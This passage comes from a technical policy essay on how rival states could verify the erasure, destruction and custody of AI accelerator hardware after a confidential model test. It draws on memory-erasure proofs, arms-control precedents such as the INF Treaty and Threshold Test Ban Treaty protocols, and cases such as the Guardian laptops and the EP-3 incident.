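| 1% of the weights (10 GB) | 1% | 299 | 0.3 seconds |
| Half of the weights (500 GB) | 50% | 5 | 5 milliseconds |

The testing state has to ask about 500 times as many questions as a developer state needs to rule out a leak of 1 per cent of its weights. If the cheat compresses the test items to 5 MB, the testing state has to ask 600,000 questions, which takes ten minutes. Random questions have almost no chance of finding a single test item.

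The published protocols use far fewer questions because their designers wanted to detect malware that fills a sizeable part of a small device's memory. Bursuc and colleagues calculate that 112 questions would reduce the chance of missing 6 kilobytes of malware in 100 kilobytes of memory to 0.1 per cent.

The verifier also has to know the right answers. With Amodo's method, it can calculate the labels itself and skip every chunk it doesn't ask about. If each chunk of HBM holds 32,768 labels of 32 bytes, 150,000 random questions would fall in about 15 per cent of the chunks. The verifier would have to repeat about 15 per cent of the prover's work, so it would need a powerful computer of its own. It can do this work while the prover is filling its memory.

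These answers could also leak secrets. At 32 bytes each, 150,000 answers add up to 4.8 MB, which could hold only a negligible part of the weights but as many as 2,400 test items. The testing state should therefore worry about leaked test items if the developer state is the verifier. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes monitoring such a connection with an optical splitter, which copies everything that leaves so that the other side can compare it with the correct output. The splitter would reveal a leak but not stop it, so cutting the power before the proof remains the better protection.

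Cankaya points out that a wrong answer might come from a stray bit flip or a software error, and that rivals need an agreed procedure for telling such faults from deliberate violations. An obvious first step is to repeat the proof with new random data, but this gives a cheat another chance. If each run catches a cheat 95 per cent of the time and the verifier forgives one failure, the cheat gets through with probability 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent. The verifier can compensate by asking more questions in the repeat.

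Cankaya argues that a state that wants to keep its cheating secret will decide not to cheat if the probability of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds the expected gain. This deterrent works better over a long series of tests than in a single one. If each proof catches cheating only half the time, a state that cheats in ten tests has about a 0.1 per cent chance of never being caught, but one that cheats only once has a 50 per cent chance, and nobody can take the test items back afterwards.

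### Where the mathematical guarantee stops

The formula for the number of questions applies to a cheat who simply lacks some of the labels. For the version with a graph, Bursuc and colleagues can prove it only for a "graph-restricted" attacker, who never guesses when calculating a hash or answering a question. They consider this attacker plausible, but their guarantee against an attacker without this restriction is much weaker.

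In the weaker guarantee, each label counts for less than its full 256 bits. Bursuc and colleagues subtract the base-2 logarithms of the number of labels and of the cheat's hash budget. For a 1 TB memory with 32-byte labels, these are about 35 and 15 bits, which leaves 206. The guarantee therefore covers only about 80 per cent of the memory, however many questions the verifier asks. A cheat might in theory keep nearly 200 GB of old data without contradicting the proof. The developer state could still conclude that most of its weights are gone, but the testing state could not be certain that 20 MB of data had been erased. No known attack exploits this gap in the proof, which Bursuc and colleagues leave to future research.

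The version in which the verifier sends the random data has no such gap, because it doesn't depend on a hash function. If the verifier asks for blocks of 64 kB instead of 32 bytes, the theorem gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting 20 MB of old data after about 167,000 requests, whatever method the cheat uses.

Amodo chose to generate the data on the device because a rack-scale system with 500 TB of storage would need two to three hours to receive it over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. But sending the data to the 13 accelerators in the example takes less than two minutes, and sending it is both faster and better proven than using the graph. The states could also skip the random questions and read everything back, which would detect a single surviving test item. If 20 MB of old data remained, about 80 million bits would be wrong, far too many to blame on faulty cells.

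### What the verifier has to know about the rack

All these calculations assume that the verifier knows how much memory the hardware has. If an accelerator reported 80 GB but contained 96 GB, it could answer every question correctly and still keep 16 GB of old data. Hiding enough extra memory for the weights would be hard because it would take several memory stacks. A flash chip that holds 20 MB would be easier to hide because it is smaller than a fingernail.

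Even the declared memory may include space that the proof does not fill. Filling the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) does not fill the accelerator's caches, which are large enough to hold the test items. Memory with error correction also stores check bits, often 8 for every 64 bits of data, and altered firmware might use them to store other data. The delegations cannot detect this from the proof, so they need an inventory of the hardware and have to open some of the machines to confirm it.

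All devices have to be full at the same time. Otherwise planted code could copy the test items from the first accelerator to the second while the verifier checks the first, and copy them back before it checks the second. The drives, the network cards and every other part that can exchange data with the accelerators therefore have to be full too. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches, so the states should disconnect any switch before the proof.

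The memory that holds the wiping program is harder to check because program code is not random. Although the verifier knows what the code should be and can ask about its contents, a cheat could compress it, hide the test items in the freed space and unpack the code to answer questions. Moving the program and repeating the proof does not help, because the hidden data can move with it. If the program runs only in volatile memory, cutting the power after the proof erases whatever remains.

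Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, address a related trick, in which a cheat moves the data meant to fill the HBM into the computer's main memory. On NVIDIA GPUs, they tested a timed challenge that forces the accelerator to read a large block of random data in an unpredictable order. The data takes longer to arrive if it has to come from main memory. Reading 10 GB would take 200 milliseconds over a 50 GB per second link, but about 3 milliseconds from HBM running at 3 TB per second. Monfared and colleagues offer their measurements as indications of how someone is using a GPU, not as proof. They can recognise a GPU's model from tiny rounding differences, but cannot tell two GPUs of the same model apart. A spare H100 in the next room could therefore pass for the one in the rack if a fast connection existed.

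Data centres would find it hard to rule out such connections, because they have to stay online. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that record a fingerprint of everything passing through any wire between a cluster and the outside world, and a gateway that removes hidden signals. Cankaya adds sensors for radio and sound. After a test between states, the rack doesn't need to be online, so the delegations can unplug it.

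### Old data beneath the new

A proof of secure erasure shows that the memory returns new data, but not whether physical traces of the old data remain in the same cells or elsewhere on the chip. Bursuc and colleagues state that their protocol is not a tool for making data unrecoverable by forensic methods. Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish their subject from permanent erasure, since malware can be removed even if a laboratory could still recover the old data.

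The difference matters most for flash drives, where the verifier can fill every address and receive correct answers to every check while old copies of the test items survive in the spare flash. Filling the drives for a day would therefore not assure the testing state that the items are gone.

HBM and main memory have almost no such spare area, and ageing leaves faint traces at most. But cutting their power for an hour already gives most of the assurance that the proof could, and both delegations can watch. The proof is more useful if the accelerators have to stay on between tests, or if the states suspect that someone has fitted a hidden power supply.

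Overwriting memory with random data and reading it back may be most useful for firmware chips, because cutting the power does not erase them. Engineers from both sides could attach a reader directly to the chip, fill it with random data, read back every byte and then install fresh firmware. They would not need to set a deadline for the chip's response, because it would have no connection to anything else that could store the data. At tens of megabytes per chip, this would take minutes. The method still requires trust that the chip has no more memory than its label states.

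### Why a signed report is weaker evidence

In device attestation, the accelerator signs a report about its own firmware and settings. This seems easier. According to NVIDIA, the check normally happens once, at startup, before the owner sends the key that decrypts the model.

The report therefore shows the state of the machine before any secrets arrived, not what its memory contains when the test is over. The states could agree on software that overwrites the memory at the end and then has the chip sign a statement confirming the overwrite. The rival would have to believe that the chip ran that software correctly, that its closed-source firmware kept no copy, and that nobody else could use the chip's signing key.

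A rival state has serious reasons to doubt a signed report that memory was erased. Intel's and AMD's processors have known flaws, and Monfared and colleagues note cheap, practical attacks on NVIDIA's protected mode. A custodian who extracts the signing key can produce a flawless report of an erasure that never happened.

Inspecting the chip would not settle the matter. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a weakness in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding or moving any component, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it. He also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

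A verifier can check software on an accelerator without a secret key. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) presents a program for NVIDIA's A100 that calculates a checksum of its own code while a verifier measures the time. If someone alters the program, the checksum comes out wrong or late. The states could use such a method to confirm that the agreed erasure program is running. But Ivanov and colleagues assume that the chip itself is trustworthy and that the verifier knows its exact configuration. Their verifier also runs in a protected area of an Intel processor inside the same machine, so the states would still have to trust a manufacturer, which they wanted to avoid.

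During a proof of secure erasure, a chip designed to cheat can fail to answer, but it cannot store more data than its memory cells can hold. The verifier has to trust that its own computer is sound, that the rack's memory has been counted correctly, and that the rack has no hidden connection. Two delegations can inspect cables and circuit boards together, but neither can inspect the inside of a finished processor without destroying it.

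## Destroying equipment with both sides watching

If two states cannot trust a drive to erase itself, they can grind it up together. They then don't have to rely on the drive's firmware, but they do have to make sure that the real drive went into the grinder and that nobody can read data from the pieces. No government seems to have published an account of destroying AI hardware in front of a rival, so the best available precedent is the destruction of missiles with both sides watching.

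### How two rivals watched each other destroy missiles

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required them to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The rules are in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987):

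1. Before a missile reached the destruction site, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance elements.
2. Immediately before the destruction, an inspector from the other side confirmed and recorded the type and number of the items. The inspector could also look inside the launch canisters.
3. The owner burned or blew up the rocket stages, crushed the front section and cut the launcher into pieces. The cuts had to avoid the assembly joints, which made it hard to put the launcher back together.
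4. If the owner burned a stage, an inspector first checked that it carried no instruments for collecting data, then watched it continuously until the burning ended.
5. The owner's representative and the leader of the inspection team both confirmed the result in writing.

The protocol also gave owners 48 hours to report a missile destroyed in an accident. After demolishing a missile shelter, the owner had to leave the ruined foundation visible to satellites for six months or until an inspection. The two countries could destroy missiles by launching them, but neither could collect data from the flight, apart from unencrypted safety data. This made it harder to use these launches as test flights.

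The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The missiles destroyed under it stayed destroyed, and one attraction of destroying test hardware is that the result likewise doesn't depend on the two states staying on good terms.

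But the INF negotiators only had to prevent anyone from using the missiles again, so sawing a launcher in half was enough. After an AI test, the delegations also have to make the data unreadable, and half a flash chip may still contain readable text. The missiles' owners could take their most secret components home before the inspectors arrived, but the delegations have to destroy the most secret components in the rack. Missile remains are also still recognisable, but nobody can match ground-up parts to a serial number, so the delegations have to establish what each part is before it goes into the grinder.

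### A procedure for the rack

The following steps adapt the missile procedure to the running example. Nobody has tried them on a real test rack, and the methods of cheating are inferred from what the equipment makes possible.

1. **Erase everything first.** Engineers destroy the storage keys, erase the drives and leave the rack unplugged for an hour. If a fragment later escapes, it then contains encrypted data without a key, or faint traces at most. A cheat could supply drives that only pretend to erase themselves. Since the drives will not survive anyway, the engineers can unsolder a few flash chips and read them directly. Their reader should display only the number of bits that are not blank, because the check could otherwise reveal secrets.
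2. **Match each part to the inventory.** The obvious trick is to swap a drive for a dummy with a copied label and keep the original. Photographs of random scratches and X-ray images, both taken before the test, are much harder to imitate than a serial number. An accelerator can also sign a fresh random number with a key derived from its fused secret. A dummy could not do this unless someone had already extracted that secret.
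3. **Set aside what the owner may keep.** Frames, cables and heat sinks contain no memory. A cheat might hide a flash chip inside a part on this list, such as a power supply. Comparing X-ray images with those of a new part would reveal an extra chip, but not a larger memory in a chip that belongs there. The safest rule is to destroy every chip that the two sides have not both agreed to spare.
4. **Destroy the rest.** Whoever supplies the grinder could build in a trap that catches whole chips. Both sides should look inside the empty machine, feed it a counted batch of worthless chips and check what comes out. The visiting delegation could also choose one machine at random from several. Someone from each side has to keep every part in sight between the inventory check and the grinder.
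5. **Inspect and mix the fragments.** Engineers pass the debris through a sieve and return any large pieces to the grinder. A guard could pocket a fragment, and weighing the debris would not reveal it. A piece 2 mm across and 1 mm thick weighs less than a hundredth of a gram, probably less than the dust left in the machine. The debris should therefore fall into a closed container that nobody can reach into. Mixing it with the remains of identical drives that never held secrets makes a stolen fragment less likely to be worth studying.
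6. **Sign a record.** It lists each part, how the engineers identified it, how they destroyed it and the size of the sieve. Both heads of delegation sign. A cheat who kept a hidden drive off the original inventory can sign this record without telling a single lie, so the inspection before the test matters more than the signatures after it.

### Shredders, grinders and furnaces

The methods differ in what they do to a flash chip, which is usually much smaller than the drive around it:

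| Method | Effect on the chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shredding | Blades cut the drive into strips or chunks | A small chip may pass between the blades whole |
| Disintegration | Knives keep cutting until the pieces fall through a screen | Pieces can be as large as the holes in the screen |
| Incineration | Heat drives the trapped charge out of the cells | Every piece has to reach the required temperature |
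| Melting | The silicon turns to liquid and loses all structure | Silicon melts only at about 1,414 °C |

Shredding alone is the weakest of these methods for rival states because it can leave chips whole. Whole chips are the easiest to read, as Wei and colleagues showed with their inexpensive reader.

NSA staff who disintegrate a solid-state device must use a machine that is on the agency's latest quarterly list of evaluated equipment and approved for that type of device. The 2026 manual specifies a particle size of 2 mm for magnetic tape but leaves the size for solid-state devices to the list. Sellers of NSA-listed machines usually quote 2 mm on edge for flash as well. NSA also tells staff to process devices in bulk where feasible and to mix the debris.

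A Chinese delegation would have little reason to rely on an American list of approved machines, but it could check a 2 mm sieve with a ruler. NSA staff remove a device's labels before destroying it. Two states should leave the labels on until the device reaches the grinder, because they need them for the inventory check.

BitRaser's summary, *NIST 800-88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, is more cautious about grinding. It recommends shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because state-of-the-art techniques might recover data from partly damaged media. BitRaser sells erasure software, so it has a commercial interest in discouraging physical destruction, but its concern is reasonable for dense storage.

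Burning the fragments after grinding would address that concern. NSA's minimum of 500 °C is far below the melting point of silicon, so the chips keep their shape but lose their stored charge. A fire at that temperature might leave a processor's fused keys readable, because a fuse stores its bit as a lasting physical change in the chip. Melting is the safer choice if the two states also want to destroy the accelerators' identities.

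### How much data fits on a fragment

The current record for flash that stores four bits per cell is 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre, according to Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026). The chip stacks 332 layers of cells. A square fragment with edges of a millimetres and a density of D gigabits per square millimetre can nominally hold

C = D × a² / 8

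gigabytes. For a 2 mm fragment, that is 37.6 × 4 / 8 = 18.8 GB, enough for 940 copies of the test items or nearly 2 per cent of the weights.

| Edge of the fragment | Nominal capacity | Copies of the test items | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 117.5 GB | 5,875 | 11.8% |
| 2 mm | 18.8 GB | 940 | 1.9% |
| 1 mm | 4.7 GB | 235 | 0.47% |
| 0.5 mm | 1.2 GB | 59 | 0.12% |
| 0.1 mm | 47 MB | 2 | 0.005% |

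A single fragment could hold the entire test unless it were smaller than about 0.065 mm, roughly the width of a hair. Grinding to that size is impractical for most machines, so the testing state cannot rely on particle size alone.

Many drives contain less dense chips. TechInsights measured 23.52 gigabits per square millimetre on a 321-layer chip from SK hynix, so a fragment 2 mm square would hold 11.8 GB. The chip measures 43.5 square millimetres and would break into only about eleven such pieces.

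Manufacturers also stack chips, and HotHardware's *SK Hynix's 321-Layer QLC NAND Is Set To Supercharge SSD Storage Capacity* describes a plan to put 32 in one package. If a 2 mm fragment kept all 32 layers of the stack at the density TechInsights measured, it could hold 376 GB, more than a third of the weights. A grinder would probably tear the stack apart, but the delegations should check this on worthless packages first.

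These figures are upper limits because they assume the fragment contains only the secret. A 1 TB drive at Kioxia's density has about 213 square millimetres of flash, or 53 fragments of 2 mm. If the drive scattered the test items evenly, each fragment would hold the equivalent of about 190 items. Many of those items would probably be incomplete, since drives spread data over several chips and a crack can run through the middle of a page.

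### What laboratories have read from bare chips

Anyone trying to read a broken chip has to measure the charge in its cells from outside, because the circuits that normally do this no longer work. Researchers have done something similar with much older memory.

*Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) describes an attempt to read the program stored in a medical device. The flash memory was on a chip with 0.25-micrometre features, which are very coarse by current standards. The researchers first wrote a test pattern to some sample chips and imaged them to locate each part of the memory. They then photographed the whole memory with a scanning electron microscope in 96 frames, merged the frames and used software to measure the brightness of each cell. If the preparation failed, they could start again with another chip, which a custodian with a single fragment of the testing state's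 drive would be unable to do.

*World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) reports a similar recovery from damaged equipment. Researchers used an electron microscope to read crash data from a car's severely damaged airbag control module, though its memory chip may not have been in pieces. EEPROM is an older kind of memory that holds far less data than a flash drive. The claim to be the first suggests that even this recovery was difficult.

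A fragment of modern flash would be much harder to read. At Kioxia's density, a 2 mm fragment contains about 37.6 billion cells, or 113 million in each of its 332 layers. The laboratory would have to expose each layer without disturbing the charge in the ones below, then distinguish 16 charge levels per cell. It would also have to undo the drive's scrambling and reconstruct text with parts of the error-correcting code missing. No published work seems to describe recovering data from a broken piece of 3D flash, but an intelligence agency that could do it would have good reason to keep it secret. A custodian can also store a fragment until the methods improve.

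Encrypted data recovered from fragments is unreadable as long as the key is gone, so a 2 mm limit on fragment size is probably enough for drives that the TEE encrypted properly. If the test items ever reached a drive in readable form, the states should burn the fragments too.

### Working memory and the accelerator package

Fragments of DRAM are much safer than fragments of flash, because DRAM loses its data without power, whatever the fragment's size. After an hour unplugged, even a whole module is almost certainly blank.

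With working memory, the danger is theft before the modules are ground up. Someone who chilled a module and carried it off in the first few seconds after shutdown might preserve almost everything on it. Starting to destroy the rack immediately could give a thief that opportunity, so the delegations should wait out the hour, measure the temperature and only then start dismantling the rack.

The main memory sits on modules that engineers can unplug and destroy cheaply. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fixed inside the accelerator's package, and cutting or drilling out a stack would probably damage the layer of silicon that connects it to the processor. Even if the processor survived, it would have no working memory, and no commercial service seems able to fit new stacks.

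For each accelerator, the two states have to choose between trusting that the loss of power erased its data and destroying the whole device. The example has 13 accelerators, so whether destruction is worth its cost depends mostly on this choice. A compromise is to replace the firmware chips on the accelerator boards, grind up the old ones and leave the package intact. The fused keys would remain, but they contain nothing from the test.

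### The Guardian's computers

In 2013 British intelligence officers supervised the destruction of computers belonging to the Guardian, a London newspaper. The Guardian had been reporting on secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and kept the documents on four laptops that had never been online, in a room guarded around the clock.

According to The Guardian's account of January 2014, carried by Zeus News, the British government threatened legal action unless the newspaper returned or destroyed the files. Officials wanted the material for forensic analysis, which would have shown how Snowden copied the documents and which reporters had examined which files. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, asked to inspect the material, then destroy it and take away the remains. The editors refused all of this and offered to destroy the machines themselves while GCHQ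 watched.

On Saturday 20 July, three members of staff spent three hours smashing the computers in the basement. GCHQ had told them to buy angle-grinders, small rotary drills and masks. Two of its technicians gave instructions and filmed the work on their phones. The staff then fed the pieces into a degausser that GCHQ had supplied, a machine that erases magnetic storage but not flash.

Privacy International's *What Does GCHQ Know About Our Devices That We Don't?* later examined the remains. The technicians had singled out particular chips, including the controllers of a keyboard and a trackpad and a small power-conversion chip. The campaign group had expected GCHQ either to destroy only the drives or to pulverise whole computers. The technicians had destroyed the USB sticks more thoroughly. According to The Washington Times (2015), every chip was removed from each stick before the parts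 were ground "close to dust".

Mustafa Al-Bassam and Richard Tynan, two technologists who studied the fragments, suggested in The Intercept's *The Way GCHQ Obliterated The Guardian's Laptops May Have Revealed More* (2015) that GCHQ had targeted every place where someone could hide data or keys. The trackpad controller, for example, can hold up to 2 megabits (250 kB), enough for 125 of the test items in the running example. Al-Bassam and Tynan asked Dell, HP and other companies which chips can store data, but none would give details publicly. Two delegations might have the same difficulty when they draw up their inventory.

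The evidence for GCHQ's reasoning is indirect. Dan Kaminsky, a security specialist, told The Intercept that the agency was doing "half theater and half genuine threat response", because The Guardian was unlikely to have hidden anything in a trackpad. Paul Johnson, the newspaper's deputy editor, called the destruction purely symbolic. Copies of the files existed in New York and Rio de Janeiro, and the reporting continued from the United States.

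The suspicion would be far more reasonable between rival states, since either might have planted code that copies data to obscure chips. The Guardian's arrangement, in which the owner destroys the equipment while the other side watches, could suit a state that fears an inspection of its drives. But letting the owner keep the remains can reveal the destruction rules of the side that gives the instructions. The British government had refused to release its rules for destroying top-secret data, but outsiders worked out some of them from the fragments. Two states can avoid this by destroying every chip in the same way, whether or not they consider it dangerous.

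### Emergency destruction on the EP-3

The crew of an American spy plane had less time than the Guardian's staff and lacked the right tools. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The EP-3E was used to intercept radio and radar signals, and its 24 crew members had computers, codes and secret manuals on board. The American pilot regained control and landed at a Chinese air base on Hainan Island.

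About 40 minutes passed between the collision and the landing, according to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). The crew first prepared to jump out, and one member recalled having about 20 minutes left to destroy the secrets. The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, completed that July and later leaked by Snowden, describes how they used that time.

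The plane had no shredder, and its only suitable tool was a dull fire axe about 16 inches long. The crew tore up paper by hand, threw laptops on the floor and hit equipment with an aluminium box of secret keys. The box burst open, and they lost time collecting its contents. They threw two laptops and most of the keys out of a hatch, but packed away another laptop undamaged because they expected to land in the sea.

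The operators wasted much of their effort smashing screens and controls, which were fragile and within reach, while the tuners and signal processors behind them survived. Only one crew member had taken part in an emergency destruction drill in flight, and eight had received no training. The plane carried a written emergency plan, but nobody consulted it.

The crew had left an inventory on the ground, but it was incomplete and did not list the files on the computers. Investigators discovered some of the secret material only when they got the plane back. Some laptops probably also held recoverable fragments of files from earlier missions that users had deleted but not overwritten.

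The investigators then repeated the crew's methods on similar computers. They planned to throw one to the floor from about five feet, changing its hard disk between tests so that each disk was dropped either once or four times. A person weighing 180 to 200 pounds stamped on two laptops until they broke apart. None of the damage was bad enough to rule out recovering the data, even from the laptops that broke apart.

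Official accounts disagree about whether the crew had enough time to destroy the sensitive material. A separate Navy investigation, which CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets* reported in redacted form, said the crew had "very little time prior to landing" and was probably still in shock. The Navy and NSA team concluded that the crew could have thrown everything sensitive overboard, and mainly blamed poor training. Both accounts accept that China probably obtained secrets. China held the crew for 11 days and returned the plane in pieces, and many of its encryption devices showed signs of having been opened.

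The investigators rated the damage from lost encryption material as low, but the damage to tactical signals intelligence as medium. The designers of the encryption equipment had assumed that an enemy would capture some of it one day, so its security depended on keys that the military could replace. Within 15 hours of the landing, the military had replaced every key except a worldwide GPS key, which had 250,000 users and took nearly two weeks. The investigators recommended designing other equipment on the same assumption, for example by encrypting laptops so that a captured one would be useless.

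A delegation at a confidential AI test could face a similar emergency if the host's soldiers entered the building. A grinder would be of little use in the few minutes available. Cutting the power would destroy the only key to the encrypted drives, and the data in the HBM would begin to decay, provided that nobody restored the power or chilled the memory. The two states could agree beforehand that either delegation may cut the power at any time, and practise doing so together before loading any secrets. The developer state needs this precaution most, because it cannot replace its weights in 15 hours as the American military replaced its keys.

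## Who keeps the equipment: the host, the visitor, a third party or a joint store

Grinding up the whole rack protects both states' secrets but destroys any evidence that someone rigged the test. If the states want to preserve that evidence, or want the accelerators back, somebody has to hold the equipment afterwards. The host (the state where the test takes place), the visiting state, a third party, or both states together could hold it. The host may be either the developer state or the testing state.

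### Why inspection and secrecy conflict

The developer state might want its model to look weaker than it is, perhaps to escape a restriction, and could supply accelerators that spoil some of the answers. If the model then scores 61 per cent where the testing state expected 80, the testing state will want to examine the accelerators in its own laboratory. But its engineers could also search them for the model's weights, and the developer state could not tell which they were doing.

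Arms-control specialists use "authentication" for giving the inspecting side confidence that an instrument gives true readings, and "certification" for giving the inspected side confidence that it reveals nothing beyond the agreed result. Each side would like to take the instrument apart in private, but private access would also let that side alter it.

Taking turns does not help, because whoever goes last can undo what the other side checked. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that no fixed order solves the problem. As a possible solution, they suggest using a radioactive source to set the order at random, without anyone knowing when the testing will end. If, for example, the sides alternate and each turn has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, there is a nine-in-ten chance that the other side will examine the machine again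 after someone alters it.

Taking private turns with the equipment requires checks that are quick, cheap and able to detect any change to it. It also works only before the test, because any private turn afterwards would expose someone's secret. Harack and colleagues mainly propose a jointly secured facility where engineers from both sides examine the equipment together, which would suit a used rack better.

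In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for monitoring AI training, Shavit (2023) argues that most attacks on a finished chip damage it in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about detecting changes made in the factory. They know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical, so dismantling one reveals little about another.

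Both can be right, because they address different attacks. An examination after the test might find a drilled package, an added wire or altered firmware, but it would probably miss a flaw built into the silicon. A state that gives up the right to take the used rack home therefore loses less than it might think, since it can look for most of the detectable changes on the spot, with the other side watching.

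### Choosing between identical sets

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar conflict over nuclear tests. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, and a new protocol in 1990 let each side measure the other's larger tests on site. The visitors ran a cable into the ground near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. The host worried that the visitors' electronics might also pick up details of the weapon's design.

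Under the protocol, the visitors brought two identical sets of instruments. The host chose one for the measurement and could examine the other. The visitors could trust the chosen set because the host had not taken it apart, and the host could trust it because the visitors had not known which set it would choose.

The set that the host examined had never been exposed to secret information, so it could be returned. Two rival states could do the same in an AI test if one delivered more accelerators than the test needs. The other would choose 13 for the test and take the rest to its laboratory, where it could destroy as many as it wanted.

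Suppose that the supplier has altered some of the accelerators and that an examination always reveals an alteration. The supplier then escapes only if every altered accelerator ends up in the test. If it delivers N accelerators and has altered m of them, the chance of this is

(13/N) × (12/(N − 1)) × …, with m factors in all.

| Accelerators delivered | One altered | Two altered | Four altered |
|---|---|---|---|
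| 26 | 50% | 24% | 4.8% |
| 52 | 25% | 5.9% | 0.26% |
| 130 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.006% |

The side that chooses should pick individual accelerators rather than one of two complete racks, because a cheat who needs four altered accelerators could put them all in the same rack and escape half the time. Random choice is still weak against a cheat who needs only one altered accelerator. Harack and colleagues warn that a single altered device inside a group of chips might expose a great deal of unencrypted data.

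The table is also too optimistic, since no laboratory can be sure of detecting every alteration. Random selection protects only against tampering that happens beforehand. To detect later changes, engineers would still have to compare the firmware before and after the test and watch the rack in between.

Baker and colleagues propose something similar for the monitoring devices that one state might attach to another's data centre. The inspected state would scan all of them and take apart a random sample. Such devices can be much simpler than an accelerator, so examining them would reveal more.

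### What treaty inspectors may bring in and take out

Other treaties rely on checks at the border. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the host's escorts examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival. If an item could do things unrelated to the inspection, the escorts impounded it until the inspectors left the country.

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, also provided for examination on arrival. Its inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object declared to be non-nuclear was non-nuclear. Such a detector only has to count neutrons, and a count of 100,000 fits into 17 bits, so the host has little reason to worry about what information leaves with the detector.

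Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons keeps a list of the instrument types it has approved and marks the items its inspectors carry. The host can check on arrival that each item matches its approved description and refuse any that does not. Approved equipment is otherwise inviolable, so it is legally protected from seizure.

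An approved list would work for an AI test, and the two states would need one anyway to agree on the accelerators' model and firmware. They could also copy the promise of inviolability. But no accelerator could meet the older requirement that equipment have no unrelated functions, because it runs whatever program someone loads. The accelerator that runs the test could also copy it or train the next model, so a border official could not tell its purpose by looking at it, as they can with a neutron counter.

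### Instruments that have seen a warhead

A test can show that an object contains no nuclear material while revealing little else. Confirming that it is a real warhead is much harder, because the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals its design. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. This closed device analyses the measurement and displays only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light.

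Cankaya describes two American systems, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for AI. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and reports only whether the object passed. TRIS uses custom electronics for one task, analysing a compressed radiation spectrum in isolation.

From 2007, Britain and Norway worked together on an information barrier to learn how a state with nuclear weapons could cooperate on verification with a state that has none. In their exercises, a harmless radioactive source stood in for the warhead. If the device had measured a real warhead, the host might have kept it permanently in case it retained some trace of the measurement. The inspectors would then have lost the chance to examine the device that took the measurement. Again, the remedy is to build several identical devices, use one and let the inspectors take another home.

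A detailed radiation spectrum might have 4,096 channels of four bytes each, about 16 kB in total, or the size of eight test items. A host could still consider it too revealing to release. The HBM of a single H100 holds nearly five million times as much data. If a nuclear-armed state would keep a simple detector box to protect one spectrum, two AI rivals should expect at least as much difficulty agreeing who keeps an accelerator.

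The warhead researchers could also choose primitive electronics, an option AI engineers don't have. A group at Princeton University built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. Harack and colleagues note that engineers can reliably image old single-layer chips with large features. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and nobody could run a trillion-weight model on parts from the 1970s.

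In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a measurement that never records the secret. The host preloads each detector with a hidden count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. If the warhead would add 400 at one position and 700 at another, the host starts those detectors at 600 and 300. Afterwards both read 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design, so the inspectors can examine the detectors freely. To stop the host from loading false counts, the inspectors decide at random which detectors measure the suspect warhead and which measure one they already trust.

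This would be ideal for an AI test, because it would no longer matter who keeps the equipment. But the H100 can run the model only with readable weights in its memory, and the test items have to be loaded into the same memory.

### If the host keeps everything

If one state has to keep the rack, the developer state is the less dangerous choice, because the testing state can replace leaked test items, while nobody can take back a copied model. But the testing state would lose its chance to examine the used machine later.

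Owning the rack would give a visitor little protection if it left the rack behind. Harack and colleagues point out that a state leaving an agreement might seize whatever is on its territory. The visitor could then demand compensation, but that would not undo the loss of a secret. Selling the rack to the host before the test would be simpler, because both sides would then plan for the worst from the start.

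American export rules cover the movement of a controlled chip out of the United States, whether the sender sells or lends it, and they also cover a change of user abroad. They would therefore apply to an American delegation in Beijing even if it kept ownership of the rack. The US government writes the rules and could license the transfer, but it would have to defend that decision at home.

Leaving the equipment with the host matters less if the host could buy the same hardware anyway. The H200, the best NVIDIA chip that China can obtain under licence, has 141 GB of HBM. Eight of them hold 1,128 GB, enough for the weights with 128 GB left for working data. The American side would still need a licence, but leaving the accelerators in China would not give the host a better type of chip than it can already import.

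### If each side takes back what it brought

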